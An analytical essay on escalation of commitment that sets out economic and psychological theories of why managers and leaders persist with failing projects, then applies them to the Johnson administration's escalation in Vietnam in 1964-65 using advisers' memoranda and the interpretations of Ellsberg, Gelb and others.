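Under Prorok's definition, Johnson would count as culpable for Vietnam even though he inherited the commitment, because he belonged to the same party as his predecessor and had been his vice-president. Voters might have blamed him for a defeat whether or not he felt responsible for the commitment. A successor with no such ties may still continue a war. In *Will Putin's War in Ukraine Continue Without Him?*, Cochran (2022) warns against assuming that a war will end because the leader who started it has gone.

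### Protecting a reputation

Managers may have a reason to escalate long before anyone threatens to dismiss them. In 1989 Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut modelled a manager who learns privately that a project is doing badly. Abandoning the project would reveal the bad news and something about the manager's ability, so the manager may prefer to continue.

In another invented example, an employer thinks a manager is equally likely to be good or poor. Good managers choose sound projects 80% of the time and poor ones 40% of the time. If the employer finds out that this manager's project was unsound, the estimated chance that the manager is good should fall from 50% to 25%. But if every manager with an unsound project keeps quiet and carries on, the employer learns nothing from seeing a project continue, and the estimate stays at 50%. The project may still fail publicly later,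 but before then the manager may find a way to save it or move to another job.

The manager gains nothing from this concealment if the employer already knows the project is unsound. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which such differences between what the manager and the employer know played a key role in whether people escalated. Berg and colleagues find this encouraging because an organisation can change who knows what but can do little about human nature.

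Other evidence fits less well with the idea that managers escalate to look competent. If they do, observers ought to take persistence as a sign of competence. When Dorison and colleagues asked people to rate a chief executive who had finished an inferior product, escalating clearly improved the ratings for integrity and benevolence. The rating for ability rose by about half as much, and that increase fell just short of statistical significance. In another of their experiments, with 1,589 participants in the final analysis, people escalated about as often in private as when they knew that someone would see their choice. People who were consciously managing their reputations should have escalated more when observed. Dorison and colleagues suggest that participants may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that an audience makes no difference. Alternatively, an online game with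 small payments may be too unlike a career.

### Avoiding a sure loss

The models above assume that people weigh probabilities and payoffs coolly. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people often fail to do so. People judge a result as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Losing $1,000 therefore feels less than twice as bad as losing $500, so many people facing a certain loss of $500 would rather toss a coin and lose either $1,000 or nothing.

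A 1986 article by Glen Whyte was among the first to apply prospect theory to escalation, according to *Prospect theory*, a TheorizeIt reference page for information systems research. In Whyte's interpretation, stopping a failing project means accepting a sure loss, while continuing offers a chance to break even. People may therefore continue even if they feel no need to justify themselves, and someone who inherited the project may be tempted too.

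Goemans and Fey also predict that leaders take risks when losing and avoid them when winning, but they derive this from the rules for keeping office. In their model, a leader whose job was safe would have no reason to gamble, while under prospect theory that leader would still be tempted. Prospect theory also doesn't require a conflict between leader and public. Voters who think of a war's costs as losses to win back may make the same mistake as their president and want to gamble just as much.

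Prospect theory is hard to apply to companies because the reference point is hard to choose. A company whose profit falls from $100 million to $80 million while its rivals earn $50 million is losing compared with last year but winning compared with its competitors. An analyst who picks the reference point after seeing the decision can make the theory fit almost any choice. Bromiley and Rau argue in *Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues* that researchers have applied reference points incompletely to firms' decisions, and that the theory doesn't justify the simple predictions about performance and risk that many of them draw from it.

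### When persisting is right

All of these accounts assume that the project should be stopped. Michael Bowen, a management researcher, questioned that assumption in 1987 with what he called decision dilemma theory. He argued that people in escalation studies often face ambiguous results, and that continuing for a while can be a sensible response. In *Contrasting Perspectives on Rationality and the Analysis of Performance Outcomes*, Bowen also discusses the argument that analysts may judge decisions irrational because of their own assumptions. In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (1988), Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues presented a simulation that produced what looked like escalation, although the simulated decision maker made no errors.

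A project that will probably fail can still be worth continuing for one more stage. Suppose, with invented figures again, that another year of research costs $10 million and will show whether a product works. There is a 30% chance that it works, and if it does, spending another $20 million would produce something worth $60 million. The research is worth −10 + 0.3 × (60 − 20) = $2 million, so the company should pay for it. Committing the whole $30 million now would be worth 0.3 × 60 − 30 = −$12 million. The difference between those figures is option value, which comes from being able to decide later with better information. The company gets that value only if it will actually stop when the research shows that the product doesn't work.

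Past spending can also be a reasonable guide to what to do next. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that considering sunk costs is rational in many situations, because they carry information, affect reputations, or leave less money and time for alternatives. According to *Mnemonomics* (2011), someone who has forgotten why they started a project can treat a large past investment as a sign that there were good reasons.

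Two of the reasons McAfee and colleagues give for persisting, information and limited time, can make continuing the better choice for everyone with a stake in the project. A third, concern for reputation, may make it better only for the person in charge. Continuing is then "rational" for that person, but it is the same behaviour that Kanodia and his co-authors treated as a problem.

Some failures are also useful. Apple's Lisa computer sold badly in the 1980s, but much of the work on it went into the Macintosh. The British government privately regarded the supersonic airliner Concorde as a commercial disaster, but stayed in partly because political and legal obstacles made it hard to leave. The business school IESE says the leader's real challenge is to tell a project like Concorde from one like the Lisa. According to *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay, most of the convincing cases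 of sunk-cost bias come from organisations, and causes such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does.

### Telling self-protection from a reasonable bet

Continuing a project through mixed results is weak evidence that a leader is protecting their position, because uncertainty can be enough to keep people spending. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) gave people with no real job at stake repeated chances to spend money on marketing a software product. Some first got clear feedback and others got ambiguous feedback, and then everyone got bad news. Those who had received ambiguous feedback escalated, and those who had received clear feedback did not. Continuing after plainly bad results is better evidence that a leader is protecting their position, although self-justification or a dislike of sure losses could also explain it.

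The most informative test would change how much the leader loses by stopping but not the project's chance of success. If offered a safe and honourable exit, a leader who was continuing to keep the job should take it, while one who was continuing because the project might succeed should carry on. Researchers can run this test in a laboratory, but in politics they mostly have to wait for a leader to retire, secure re-election or hand over to someone with no ties to the original decision. Each of those events tends to bring other changes, as in Angola.

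Archives can show what a leader wanted to know. The option value of continuing comes from learning something and acting on it, so a leader who continues for that reason should ask for the odds of failure, fund tests that could produce unwelcome results, and decide beforehand which results would end the project. A leader who is protecting a position has reason to avoid those questions or keep the answers private. Memoranda that recommend a course without estimating the harm its failure would do don't prove a bad motive, since busy officials leave things out. But if a leader asked for the odds, heard that they were poor, kept the answer secret and went on, uncertainty about the project would be a weak explanation for continuing. A sincere fear of what defeat would do to the country might still be a good explanation, so it matters whether the leader ever compared that harm with the likely harm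 of continuing.

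## What did American officials believe when they escalated in Vietnam?

Lyndon Johnson's advisers estimated the odds of success in the Vietnam War several times before he expanded it. Many of their papers are now public, along with recordings of his telephone calls, so readers can compare the main decisions of 1964 and 1965 with the forecasts he had at the time.

Vietnam split in two in 1954, after France lost its colonial war there. A communist government in Hanoi ruled the North, with help from China and the Soviet Union. In the South, Viet Cong guerrillas fought the American-backed government in Saigon. Hanoi supplied the guerrillas and later sent its own army to reinforce them. American officials feared that if the South fell to communism, its neighbours would too, and allies elsewhere would stop trusting American promises. In its summary of the Pentagon Papers, The New York Times reported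 that four administrations had deepened the American stake in Vietnam, often more than they realised.

The United States had about 3,000 military personnel in South Vietnam at the end of 1961 and about 16,000 at the end of 1963, officially as advisers. *I Made Mistakes* (2019), a history of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's Vietnam policy, puts the number at 23,300 at the start of 1965, more than 60,000 by April and more than 184,000 by the end of that year. It reached about 385,000 at the end of 1966 and 486,000 at the end of 1967. Dawes (2021) notes in *A Recommendation for Troop Increases* that the force later passed half a million. It was about 536,000 at the end of 1968.

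McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, were serving under John Kennedy in November 1961 when they considered a proposal to send 8,000 troops to Vietnam. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Rusk and McNamara's Memorandum to Kennedy*, they thought this too few to change the situation but enough to draw the United States in further. They therefore concluded that Kennedy should commit himself fully to preventing a communist victory.

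### The calls of 27 May 1964

Johnson telephoned Richard Russell, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, shortly before telling McGeorge Bundy that Vietnam was not worth fighting for. According to the transcript, *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 27 May 1964*, edited by McKee, High and Dunn, Johnson asked how important Vietnam was. Russell answered, "It isn't important a damn bit", though he allowed that it mattered psychologically. He said that if he had to choose between sending Americans to fight and pulling out, he would pull out. He also suggested helping someone into power in Saigon who would ask the Americans to leave.

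Johnson said his advisers thought the United States had to show some force and did not expect China to intervene. He and Russell expected that it would. China never sent combat troops into the South, so the advisers were right on this point.

Later in the call Johnson asked, "they'd impeach a President, though, that'd run out, wouldn't they?" Russell replied, "No, sir, I don't think they would." Johnson talked over him, saying that everyone he spoke to except Senator Wayne Morse told him to go in. But Johnson had earlier named two other senators who wanted to get out, and Russell had told him about another. As with Bundy, Johnson may have been drawing Russell out. If he did fear impeachment, he saw more danger in withdrawing than Russell, one of the Senate's most experienced members, did. Russell did think that going in would fit the public's general attitude better than leaving.

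Russell also doubted that McNamara was objective, because he had the impression that McNamara felt it was "up to him personally" to make the policy work. That is close to what Staw meant by self-justification. Russell advised Johnson to send people to Vietnam who were new to the problem and had few preconceptions.

Johnson looked for other opinions. In the Bundy call, according to the University of Virginia Press transcript, he asked who might have a fresh approach and wanted to hear the columnist Walter Lippmann argue the matter with McNamara. Johnson, Lippmann and McNamara met that afternoon with Bundy and George Ball, the under secretary of state. According to Bundy, Lippmann thought the United States should arrange a diplomatic settlement, let Hanoi take control and walk away. Bundy disagreed, and also pointed out that a president could threaten force without having decided to use it.

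Neither call led directly to war. Johnson told Russell that McNamara had hoped to avoid attacking the North until the presidential election in November. In August, after reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, Johnson ordered air strikes and Congress authorised him to use force. He began sustained bombing only after winning the election by a landslide.

### "Even if it fails"

On 27 January 1965, Bundy told Johnson that he and McNamara were now "pretty well convinced" that current policy could lead only to "disastrous defeat" (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, 1965). The United States was refusing to take wider action until Saigon had a stable government, but the two men saw no real hope of such a government while Washington held back.

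They offered two alternatives. The United States could use its military power to force the communists to change course, or it could negotiate and try to save what little it could without adding much to the military risk. Both men leaned towards force, but wanted officials to study both options and debate them in front of Johnson. Rusk disagreed. He accepted that things were going badly, but thought escalating and withdrawing would both have such bad consequences that the government had to make its present policy work.

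Bundy and McNamara forecast "disastrous defeat" if Johnson didn't change course. They were not predicting that escalation would fail, and they had a reason to make the current policy look bleak because they wanted to replace it. Still, the memorandum is strong evidence that Johnson knew how badly the war was going. McNamara noted that Johnson had already read it when the two men presented their views to him that day, with Rusk present.

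Eleven days later Bundy returned from South Vietnam, where the Viet Cong had attacked an American base at Pleiku during his visit. In a memorandum of 7 February, he warned that without new American action defeat "appears inevitable", probably within the next year or so. He sensed "inner doubts" among senior members of the American mission in Saigon, though they outwardly remained determined. But he also found grounds for hope. South Vietnamese forces had reported more Viet Cong dead in January than in any earlier month of the war, and he thought the population was tougher than recent events suggested. He wrote that the struggle would be long even at best, and that the government should make that clear to the American people.

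McGeorge Bundy set out his proposal in an annex included in the Pentagon Papers. In *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*, he recommended continuing air and naval attacks on the North, which would rise and fall with Viet Cong violence in the South. He could not estimate the odds of success accurately, but said they might be "somewhere between 25% and 75%". He argued that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it", because at a minimum it would "damp down the charge" that the United States had not done all it could. He thought this charge would matter in many countries, including the United States. He also expected the bombing to help deter guerrilla wars elsewhere, though he conceded that failure in Vietnam for any reason would gravely weaken this deterrent.

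This argument made the odds of success almost irrelevant. Suppose success would be better than stopping now by G, and failing later would be worse than stopping now by H. If the probability of success is p, escalation is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)H. Bundy claimed that failing after an effort was better than stopping without one, which makes H negative and escalation worthwhile at any odds. His claim depends on the losses from failure staying small, and he did warn of American air losses and of a possible costly effort against the North's air defences. But he was writing about bombing, before Johnson had sent combat troops.

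The desperate proposals Ellsberg describes leave out the likelihood of victory, but Bundy at least guessed at it and listed some costs. The charge he wanted to dampen could also hurt the country as well as Johnson, if it led an ally to doubt American effort. Bundy's sentence lists avoiding blame as a benefit of bombing, but it doesn't show how much that benefit mattered to him or whether Johnson accepted it.

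Others had already questioned whether bombing would do much for Saigon. A 1969 State Department study, later published by the National Security Archive, found that intelligence analysts had expected the South Vietnamese to be elated at first and then disillusioned if air strikes did not end the war quickly. In March 1964, McNamara had rejected the political benefit to Saigon as a reason for bombing.

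Johnson approved sustained bombing within weeks, and the campaign, Rolling Thunder, began on 2 March. He was reluctant to announce the change. On 16 February Bundy told him in another memorandum that those who favoured continuing attacks saw doing so as "a major watershed decision", but that whether to declare the policy publicly was a separate question. When the government explained the bombing, it said the aim was to stop men and supplies from reaching the South. The Pentagon Papers' *The Air War in North Vietnam* identifies Hanoi's will to fight as the real early target.

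### Seventy per cent to avoid humiliation

Marines landed in March, and McNamara's assistant secretary John McNaughton tried to work out what the United States was fighting for. He gave 70% of the weight to avoiding "a humiliating US defeat (to our reputation as a guarantor)". He gave 20% to keeping South Vietnam and neighbouring territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% to giving the South Vietnamese a better and freer life.

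A guarantor's reputation belongs to the country, and ordinary citizens could reasonably care about it too, so these percentages don't prove that officials were protecting themselves, as people often claim. The percentages also measure how important each aim was, not how McNaughton saw the odds. His paper, *Plan of Action for South Vietnam* (1965), was a working draft, and in the copy that Hostos Community College reproduces, the annex is dated 24 March and labelled "first draft". The paper discussed several outcomes between victory and defeat, including a ceasefire and a coalition government, and allowed that the United States might have to reconsider the least it would accept.

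By June the bombing had raised morale in Saigon, but Hanoi had not given way and the Viet Cong were again mounting large attacks. Johnson was close to a decision that would raise the American force from about 70,000 to more than 200,000. Ball urged him to turn back, arguing in a memorandum of 1 July that heavy casualties would start "a well-nigh irreversible process", after which the United States could not stop short of its full objectives without national humiliation. He thought humiliation more likely than success, even after "terrible costs".

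Ball instead proposed holding the force at 72,000 men, restricting its combat role and negotiating for a coalition government in Saigon that would include the Viet Cong's political organisation. He expected this to be humiliating too, but he thought the damage would be limited and short-lived. In the notation above, he believed H was large and would grow with every increase in the force.

Rusk argued in his own memorandum that day that if American commitments became unreliable, the communist world would draw conclusions leading to "our ruin and almost certainly to a catastrophic war". If he was right, G was enormous, and even a poor chance of success might justify a large war. The Pentagon Papers describe Ball as the only senior official arguing for de-escalation. He and Rusk disagreed most about how much harm leaving would do, which neither could measure. News from the battlefield would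 have been no more help in settling that disagreement two months earlier or two years later.

McNamara wanted more troops and, at first, much heavier bombing. *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965* records that he told Johnson the Viet Cong were winning and the chances of a favourable settlement under present conditions were small. He listed three choices: withdraw, hold the force at about 75,000, or expand it.

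McNaughton wrote in mid-July that even with 200,000 to 400,000 American troops, the chance of winning by 1968 was only 50-50. On 20 July, after a visit to Saigon, McNamara sent Johnson a more hopeful forecast, writing that his programme "stands a good chance of achieving an acceptable outcome within a reasonable time". He expected about 500 American deaths a month by the end of the year. The Pentagon Papers comment that he never made such an optimistic statement about Vietnam again while he was defense secretary, "except in public".

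That optimism probably came too late to persuade Johnson. On 17 July, while McNamara was still in Saigon, his deputy Cyrus Vance cabled him that Johnson had approved the plan for 34 American battalions. *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, part of the Pentagon Papers, infers that Johnson spent much of the time before his announcement weighing the politics. McNamara may have believed his forecast, or he may have written it to support a decision he knew Johnson had made. He had certainly changed other parts of his advice. On 1 July he had recommended mining North Vietnam's harbours, but by 20 July he proposed it only as a possible reprisal. The Pentagon Papers suggest, but could not prove, that he had learned Johnson would not accept the mining.

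Johnson approved a force of about 175,000 and left open whether to send another 100,000 men in 1966. He refused to call up the reserves, a decision the Pentagon Papers attribute mainly to political feasibility. On 28 July he announced an immediate increase to 125,000 and said he would send more later, but he did not tell the public how large a force he had approved.

### Even odds of a stalemate

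The new troops stopped South Vietnam from collapsing. In early November, McNamara drafted another paper and discussed it with Johnson on the 7th. He thought that staying at roughly the present level would lead to an unstable compromise that would be hard to defend at home and damage American influence abroad. He recommended more troops and heavier bombing after a pause. But he warned that this would not guarantee success, and that the odds were even that early 1967 would bring "stagnation at a higher level" and a choice about whether to send still more troops.

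The enemy then grew faster than American planners had expected. In mid-November American and North Vietnamese regulars fought in the Ia Drang Valley, where more than 200 Americans died and, by American count, more than 1,200 on the other side. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, estimated that the communists were adding 15 battalions every three months, while the planned American reinforcements would add seven. McNamara flew to Saigon again at the end of the month.

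On his return, McNamara recommended in a memorandum of 30 November 1965 that the United States have about 400,000 troops in Vietnam by the end of 1966, with perhaps another 200,000 in 1967. He told Johnson that even this "will not guarantee success". He put the odds at about even that the communists would match the build-up, leaving a military standoff at a much higher level, with the effort to secure the countryside still stalled and some chance of Chinese intervention. Notes in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume III, Vietnam, June–December 1965* indicate that Johnson saw both this memorandum and a revised version of 7 December. On 13 December McNamara circulated a plan for 367,800 troops by the end of 1966.

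These estimates show that McNamara, the war's most prominent planner, did not expect a quick or assured victory and told Johnson so before the largest increases. On this evidence, he did not mislead Johnson about the risk of a stalemate, though the public heard a more confident account. The estimates do not show that he thought the war was hopeless. He judged a stalemate as likely as not, which left a better outcome possible, and he seems to have thought that withdrawal would do serious harm.

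The 37-day bombing pause that began on 24 December also had more than one purpose. McNamara wanted to give Hanoi a last chance to negotiate without losing face, and to prepare Americans for further escalation. In a note filed with the LBJ Library's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversations with Members of Congress Relating to South Vietnam* (1965), Bundy wrote that his basic reason for supporting the pause was that "we are going to have to do these other tough things in January", and he thought "the peace-lovers" would support them more readily after a pause. The government did pursue talks during the pause, but it resumed bombing on 31 January.

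### Who was hopeful?

Some military planners were more confident than McNamara. Under the plan behind the July build-up, American and allied forces would stop losing by the end of 1965 and go on the offensive in the first half of 1966. If the enemy kept fighting, destroying its remaining forces would take another year to a year and a half, so the war would be over by the end of 1967. Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeatedly blamed disappointing results on limits on the bombing, and asked Johnson to lift those limits.

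Intelligence agencies also disagreed about whether escalation would work. In July 1965 most of them judged that much heavier bombing, including attacks on oil stores, might eventually hurt the Viet Cong enough to make them consider negotiating. Analysts at the State Department and the army dissented, pointing out that the communists could move large amounts of equipment over difficult ground by primitive means and that bombers could not do irreparable damage to their routes.

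When Johnson approved attacks on the oil stores in 1966, the early results looked excellent. By 1 August, a month after the first strikes, the attacks had destroyed 70% of the North's large storage capacity. But they had destroyed only 7% of its dispersed storage, and in September the intelligence agencies found no sign of a fuel shortage. The CIA had warned in June, before the strikes, that destroying most of the large stores would not by itself stop Hanoi from supporting the war. Each new step could hit its targets or raise Saigon's morale without changing the course of the war. These were real successes, and an official who became more hopeful after one was not necessarily deceiving himself, although by 1966 he had seen earlier successes fail to change the war.

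McNamara's later reports also mix hope and doubt. In October 1966 he wrote, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, that he was "a little less pessimistic" in one respect, because the army had done somewhat better than he expected and had prevented a communist military victory. On 5 November, after meeting Johnson at his Texas ranch, he likewise told reporters that the communists had been approaching possible victory some 15 months earlier, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. But in private he had told Johnson that bombing was not stopping the flow of men and supplies into the South, and had urged him to level it off and hold the force at 470,000.

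The Joint Chiefs objected to almost every part of that advice and asked for a sharper attack on the North. Johnson sided with McNamara and approved the limit in November. That limit still allowed about 85,000 more troops than were in Vietnam at the end of the year.

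## Why did they escalate anyway?

An early and popular explanation was that nobody had meant to fight a large war. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in Kennedy's White House, argued in *The Bitter Heritage* (1967) that each step into Vietnam was "reasonably regarded at the time as the last that would be necessary". Each time a step failed, officials promised that one more small step would succeed. Schlesinger thought the country had wandered into a quagmire this way, and that it was unfair to look for guilty men.

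Ellsberg attacked this account in *The Quagmire Myth and the Stalemate Machine*, an essay in the Congressional Research Service's *The "Pentagon Papers" and Related U.S. Press Reports* (1971). He tested it on Kennedy's decision of November 1961, using facts from Schlesinger's own books. Kennedy had sent General Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, a White House adviser, to Saigon. They recommended more military advisers and the troop commitment that Rusk and McNamara thought too small. Taylor said he did not believe the programme would save South Vietnam without the troops. Kennedy sent the advisers but not the troops, so nobody had promised him that his choice would work. He told Schlesinger that sending troops would be like taking a drink, because the effect would wear off and he would have to take another.

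Officials led The New York Times to report, falsely, that Taylor did not favour sending combat troops. Anyone following the news would have found the quagmire account convincing, because officials had concealed the advice that contradicted it.

In December 1971, Schlesinger conceded that the desire to preserve American prestige and avoid a larger war had mattered more than anyone's predictions. But he still believed that Johnson found it "viscerally inconceivable" that the United States could fail to defeat "a collection of night-riders in black pajamas". McNamara's estimate of even odds of a stalemate doesn't refute this, because a president can read such an estimate and still assume that the other side will give in first. Betts (1983), in *Misadventure Revisited*, adds that Johnson distrusted the Joint Chiefs, and that some of his civilian aides saw bleak military estimates as ploys by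 generals to protect their reputations.

### The stalemate machine

Ellsberg proposed instead that presidents acted as if they followed three rules whenever South Vietnam seemed about to fall. *Papers on the War* (Ellsberg, 1972) sets out the rules in full.

Rule 1 is not to lose South Vietnam to communist control, or appear likely to lose it, before the next election.

Rule 2 lists what a president should avoid unless Rule 1 makes it essential. Roughly in the order in which a president would give way, the list runs:

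1. bomb South Vietnam or Laos
2. bomb North Vietnam
3. send combat troops to Vietnam
4. send combat troops to Laos or Cambodia
5. impose wartime controls at home
6. destroy Hanoi, Haiphong or the North's dikes, or mine Haiphong harbour
7. mobilise the reserves
8. openly take over government and military command in the South
9. invade the North
10. use nuclear weapons

Under Rule 3, the president should minimise the risk of losing within the next six months, as far as he can without taking any step on the list. If the risk is still significant, he should take only the listed steps needed to make it very low. He may then use those steps fully to improve the chances of an eventual victory, and he should never appear to have given up on victory.

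Ellsberg traced the first two rules to American politics around 1950. After the communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, Republicans accused the Truman administration of losing China, and Senator Joseph McCarthy accused it of harbouring traitors. Then Chinese troops entered the Korean War, and Americans tired of fighting on the ground in Asia. The politicians most likely to punish a president for losing another Asian country would also punish him for an expensive land war, because they thought a resolute president could win with air power and Asian allies. A president who expected no quick victory therefore did enough to avoid losing and little more.

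Neither sunk costs nor self-justification can explain why Truman decided in May 1950 to help pay for France's war in Indochina, because American troops were not fighting there and the United States had no earlier promise to keep. Officials estimated that France had little chance of winning. Ellsberg infers that Truman's administration mainly wanted to avoid losing Indochina so soon after China. But the administration also had a Cold War reason to help, and Ellsberg accepts that strategic and domestic fears reinforced each other.

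### How escalation produced optimism

Ellsberg found that presidents made their major new commitments in periods of crisis and pessimism, and that the optimism came afterwards. This contradicts the quagmire account, which implies that they escalated when they felt hopeful.

Ellsberg thought this happened partly through ordinary office routine. To get money from Congress without alarming it, officials said publicly that the new programme would succeed. New people went out to run the programme and reported on their own results. He tells of an American division commander who rebuked an adviser for continuing to report Viet Cong hamlets in his district: "you're writing our own report card in this country. Why are you failing us?" In April 1963 the American commander in Saigon told a conference in Honolulu that the war might be over by Christmas.

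The Viet Cong made this worse by usually lying low while they studied a new American programme. Americans learned about the enemy largely by fighting them, so they took a drop in fighting as a sign that the enemy was weak. So American hopes could be highest just when the enemy was preparing a major attack, as in late 1967, before the Tet offensive.

While the hope lasted, presidents adopted more ambitious aims and tolerated rising costs. By the next crisis, they had committed more prestige and more lives to the war, so they had more reason to follow Rule 1. Meanwhile, Hanoi tended to match each American increase. In January 1966, McNaughton described the result as "an escalating military stalemate".

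### The decisions of 1965

Most of what Johnson did in 1965 fits the rules. He began sustained bombing of the North after his advisers warned of defeat, and when this failed to stop the Viet Cong, he moved to the next item on the list and sent combat troops in large numbers. He did not call up the reserves, mine Haiphong or invade the North, none of which was needed to prevent an immediate collapse. Ellsberg, who was working at the Pentagon that summer, helped draft an announcement of a reserve call-up that the administration then abandoned.

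The rules predict the kind of step better than its size. They don't explain why Johnson approved 175,000 troops rather than 100,000. He roughly doubled the force in 1966, after the danger of collapse had passed. Rule 3 allows this, since a president may make full use of a step he has already taken, but it would also have allowed a much smaller or larger increase. Ellsberg wrote the rules after studying the decisions, so it isn't surprising that they fit. He said he could not prove, "or even feel sure", that any president had seen the problem this way.

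A forecast Ellsberg made in March 1971 is a fairer test. He wrote that Richard Nixon, Johnson's successor, believed he could not win a second term unless he kept Saigon from falling during his first. Nixon withdrew troops but renewed the bombing when the North attacked in 1972, and he signed a peace agreement only after his re-election. This is what Ellsberg expected, although the timing of the agreement also depended on Hanoi and Saigon.

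The timing of Johnson's escalation is harder to explain, because in February 1965 the next presidential election was more than three and a half years away. According to Kenneth O'Donnell, Kennedy's chief of staff, Kennedy had told Senator Mike Mansfield in 1963 that he would withdraw completely, but only in 1965, after winning re-election. Betts doubts that Kennedy intended this, because Kennedy kept sending advisers and publicly reaffirming the commitment. But if presidents only wanted to avoid losing before an election, 1965 would have been the best time to withdraw, and Johnson sent an army that year instead.

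In his 1971 essay, Ellsberg answers this by counting more than the next presidential vote as domestic politics, including congressional elections, bills before Congress, the president's place in history and the future of his party. Presidents surely care about all of these. But with a list this long, every year is a bad year to lose a war, and it is hard to imagine a decision that would prove the rule wrong.

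### "The system worked"

Leslie Gelb, who directed the task force that produced the Pentagon Papers, agreed with Ellsberg that presidents took the smallest step they thought necessary. By his account, the Joint Chiefs told Johnson they could promise success in the air war only if he let them bomb for eight weeks with every target open from the start. Johnson instead released the targets gradually over four years. Gelb says presidents rejected nearly every proposal that came with a promise of victory and rejected proposals to leave.

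Gelb disagreed with Ellsberg about why presidents continued the war. He thought fear of losing office played some part, but that they mainly wanted to protect American prestige and prevent a larger war elsewhere. Most Americans shared this reasoning, and Gelb pointed out that Ellsberg did too until well into 1967. Gelb thought the leaders' mistake was to weigh "the imagined costs of losing, and not the real costs of 'winning'".

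Gelb and Betts (1979) extended this argument in *The Irony of Vietnam*, claiming that the policy failed but the decision-making system worked. Successive administrations wanted to prevent a communist victory, and the system sustained that commitment even as it became more expensive. The publisher's summary describes the presidents as aware of the risks and "under no illusion about the outcome". On this view, better forecasts would not have helped much, because officials already had fairly good ones and the fault lay in an aim that almost nobody questioned.

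It is generous to say the system "worked" when officials compared ways of holding South Vietnam but seldom asked what holding it was worth. Betts cites the political scientist Richard Neustadt's criticism that the National Security Council staff never seriously examined getting out in 1964 and 1965. Betts replies that such a study was politically dangerous because a leak would have undermined support for the commitment. That may well be true, but it means that a government's commitment to an aim can make the aim too risky for officials to examine.

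In a January 1972 letter to The New York Review of Books, Morton Halperin wrote that he thought everyone in the dispute agreed that the leaders held three beliefs: that Hanoi would eventually relent if the United States showed enough determination, that South Vietnam was vital to American security, and that losing it could drive them from power and revive McCarthyism. The remaining question was which belief would have had to change for the policy to change. Schlesinger emphasised the hope that Hanoi would relent, Ellsberg emphasised the fear of punishment at home, and Gelb emphasised both that fear and the belief that South Vietnam was vital to security. Halperin found it difficult to separate the three beliefs because the leaders held them all at once.

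He also observed that nearly all the officials responsible still considered the policy correct. This is weak evidence that they had been sincere. Many had left government and no longer had an office to protect, but self-justification would also lead people to defend a war they had helped to start.

### Choice and credibility

The historian Fredrik Logevall's *Choosing War* (1999) puts more weight on individual choice. It concentrates on August 1963 to February 1965, when he thinks Johnson could realistically have withdrawn. Important allies and leading Senate Democrats doubted the war, and Saigon's weakness gave Johnson a ready excuse to leave. Logevall argues that Johnson and his advisers chose war to protect the country's credibility, the Democratic Party's and their own. The New York Review of Books quotes his judgement that in August 1964 officials were at the very least "hoping desperately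 for a pretext" to show American strength.

Personal credibility can explain the escalation in 1965 better than the election calendar. A president may dread being the man who lost a war even if the voters would forgive him. Ellsberg repeats a report that one of Johnson's closest advisers called him almost daily in the spring of 1965 to tell him not to be "the first American President to lose a war".

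Betts sees much less room for choice. He writes that until 1968 officials in Washington, with few exceptions, assumed that the United States had to save South Vietnam, and that only mavericks in the Senate opposed the crucial decisions of the mid-1960s. For most of the decade, polls showed that nearly two-thirds of the public favoured continuing or intensifying the war. But most of those polls came after the president had committed the country, so they don't show how people would have reacted if he had argued for leaving.

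Part of the disagreement is about how much weight to give private doubt. Private doubters such as Russell could have given political cover to a president looking for a way out, but a president who expected them to keep quiet in public would have seen little protection in them.

Other historians take the leaders' public reasons closer to face value. The Common Reader's *Revisionism as a Substitute for Victory* describes a school that traces the war to a "sincere and even laudable desire to resist communist expansion". American governments had tried to stop communism from spreading since the 1940s, a policy called containment, and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 had persuaded many officials that communist leaders would try conquest. If American leaders believed that abandoning one ally would invite attacks on others, they could escalate despite poor odds and without thinking of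 their careers.

Ellsberg called each post-war president, to varying degrees, a "true believer" in the premises of the Cold War. He also thought presidents saw their own humiliation as a setback for the United States and their re-election as good for it. If so, a president might not know whether he was protecting the country or his job.

### Would losing have ended Johnson's presidency?

When Johnson raised the possibility of impeachment, Russell said he didn't think it would happen. In February 1965, Vice President Hubert Humphrey went further and argued that leaving Vietnam had become unusually safe.

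Humphrey wrote his memorandum ten days after the attack on Pleiku. Lawrence's *The Prisoner of Events in Vietnam* reproduces much of it. "It is always hard to cut losses," Humphrey wrote, but 1965 was "the year of minimum political risk" for doing so. He argued that, after the landslide, Johnson could for the first time deal with Vietnam without worrying about the Republican right, and that a larger war would create opponents among liberal Democrats, independents, trade unions and churches. He added that public support for fighting China in Korea had not lasted, even though that war had United Nations backing and an obvious invasion to justify it.

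Humphrey wanted a negotiated settlement, not a simple withdrawal, and was willing to keep up some military pressure while seeking it. Hanoi might have refused any terms that Johnson could defend at home. Johnson's aide Bill Moyers later said he had given him the memorandum, but it is not certain that Johnson read it.

Humphrey was largely right about where the opposition would come from. In March 1968 Eugene McCarthy, an antiwar senator from Johnson's own party, won 42.4% of the vote in the New Hampshire primary against Johnson's 49.5%. Later that month Johnson announced he would not run again. But Betts notes that hawks outnumbered doves among McCarthy's voters by nearly three to two. Many seem to have disliked Johnson's handling of the war without wanting to leave Vietnam.

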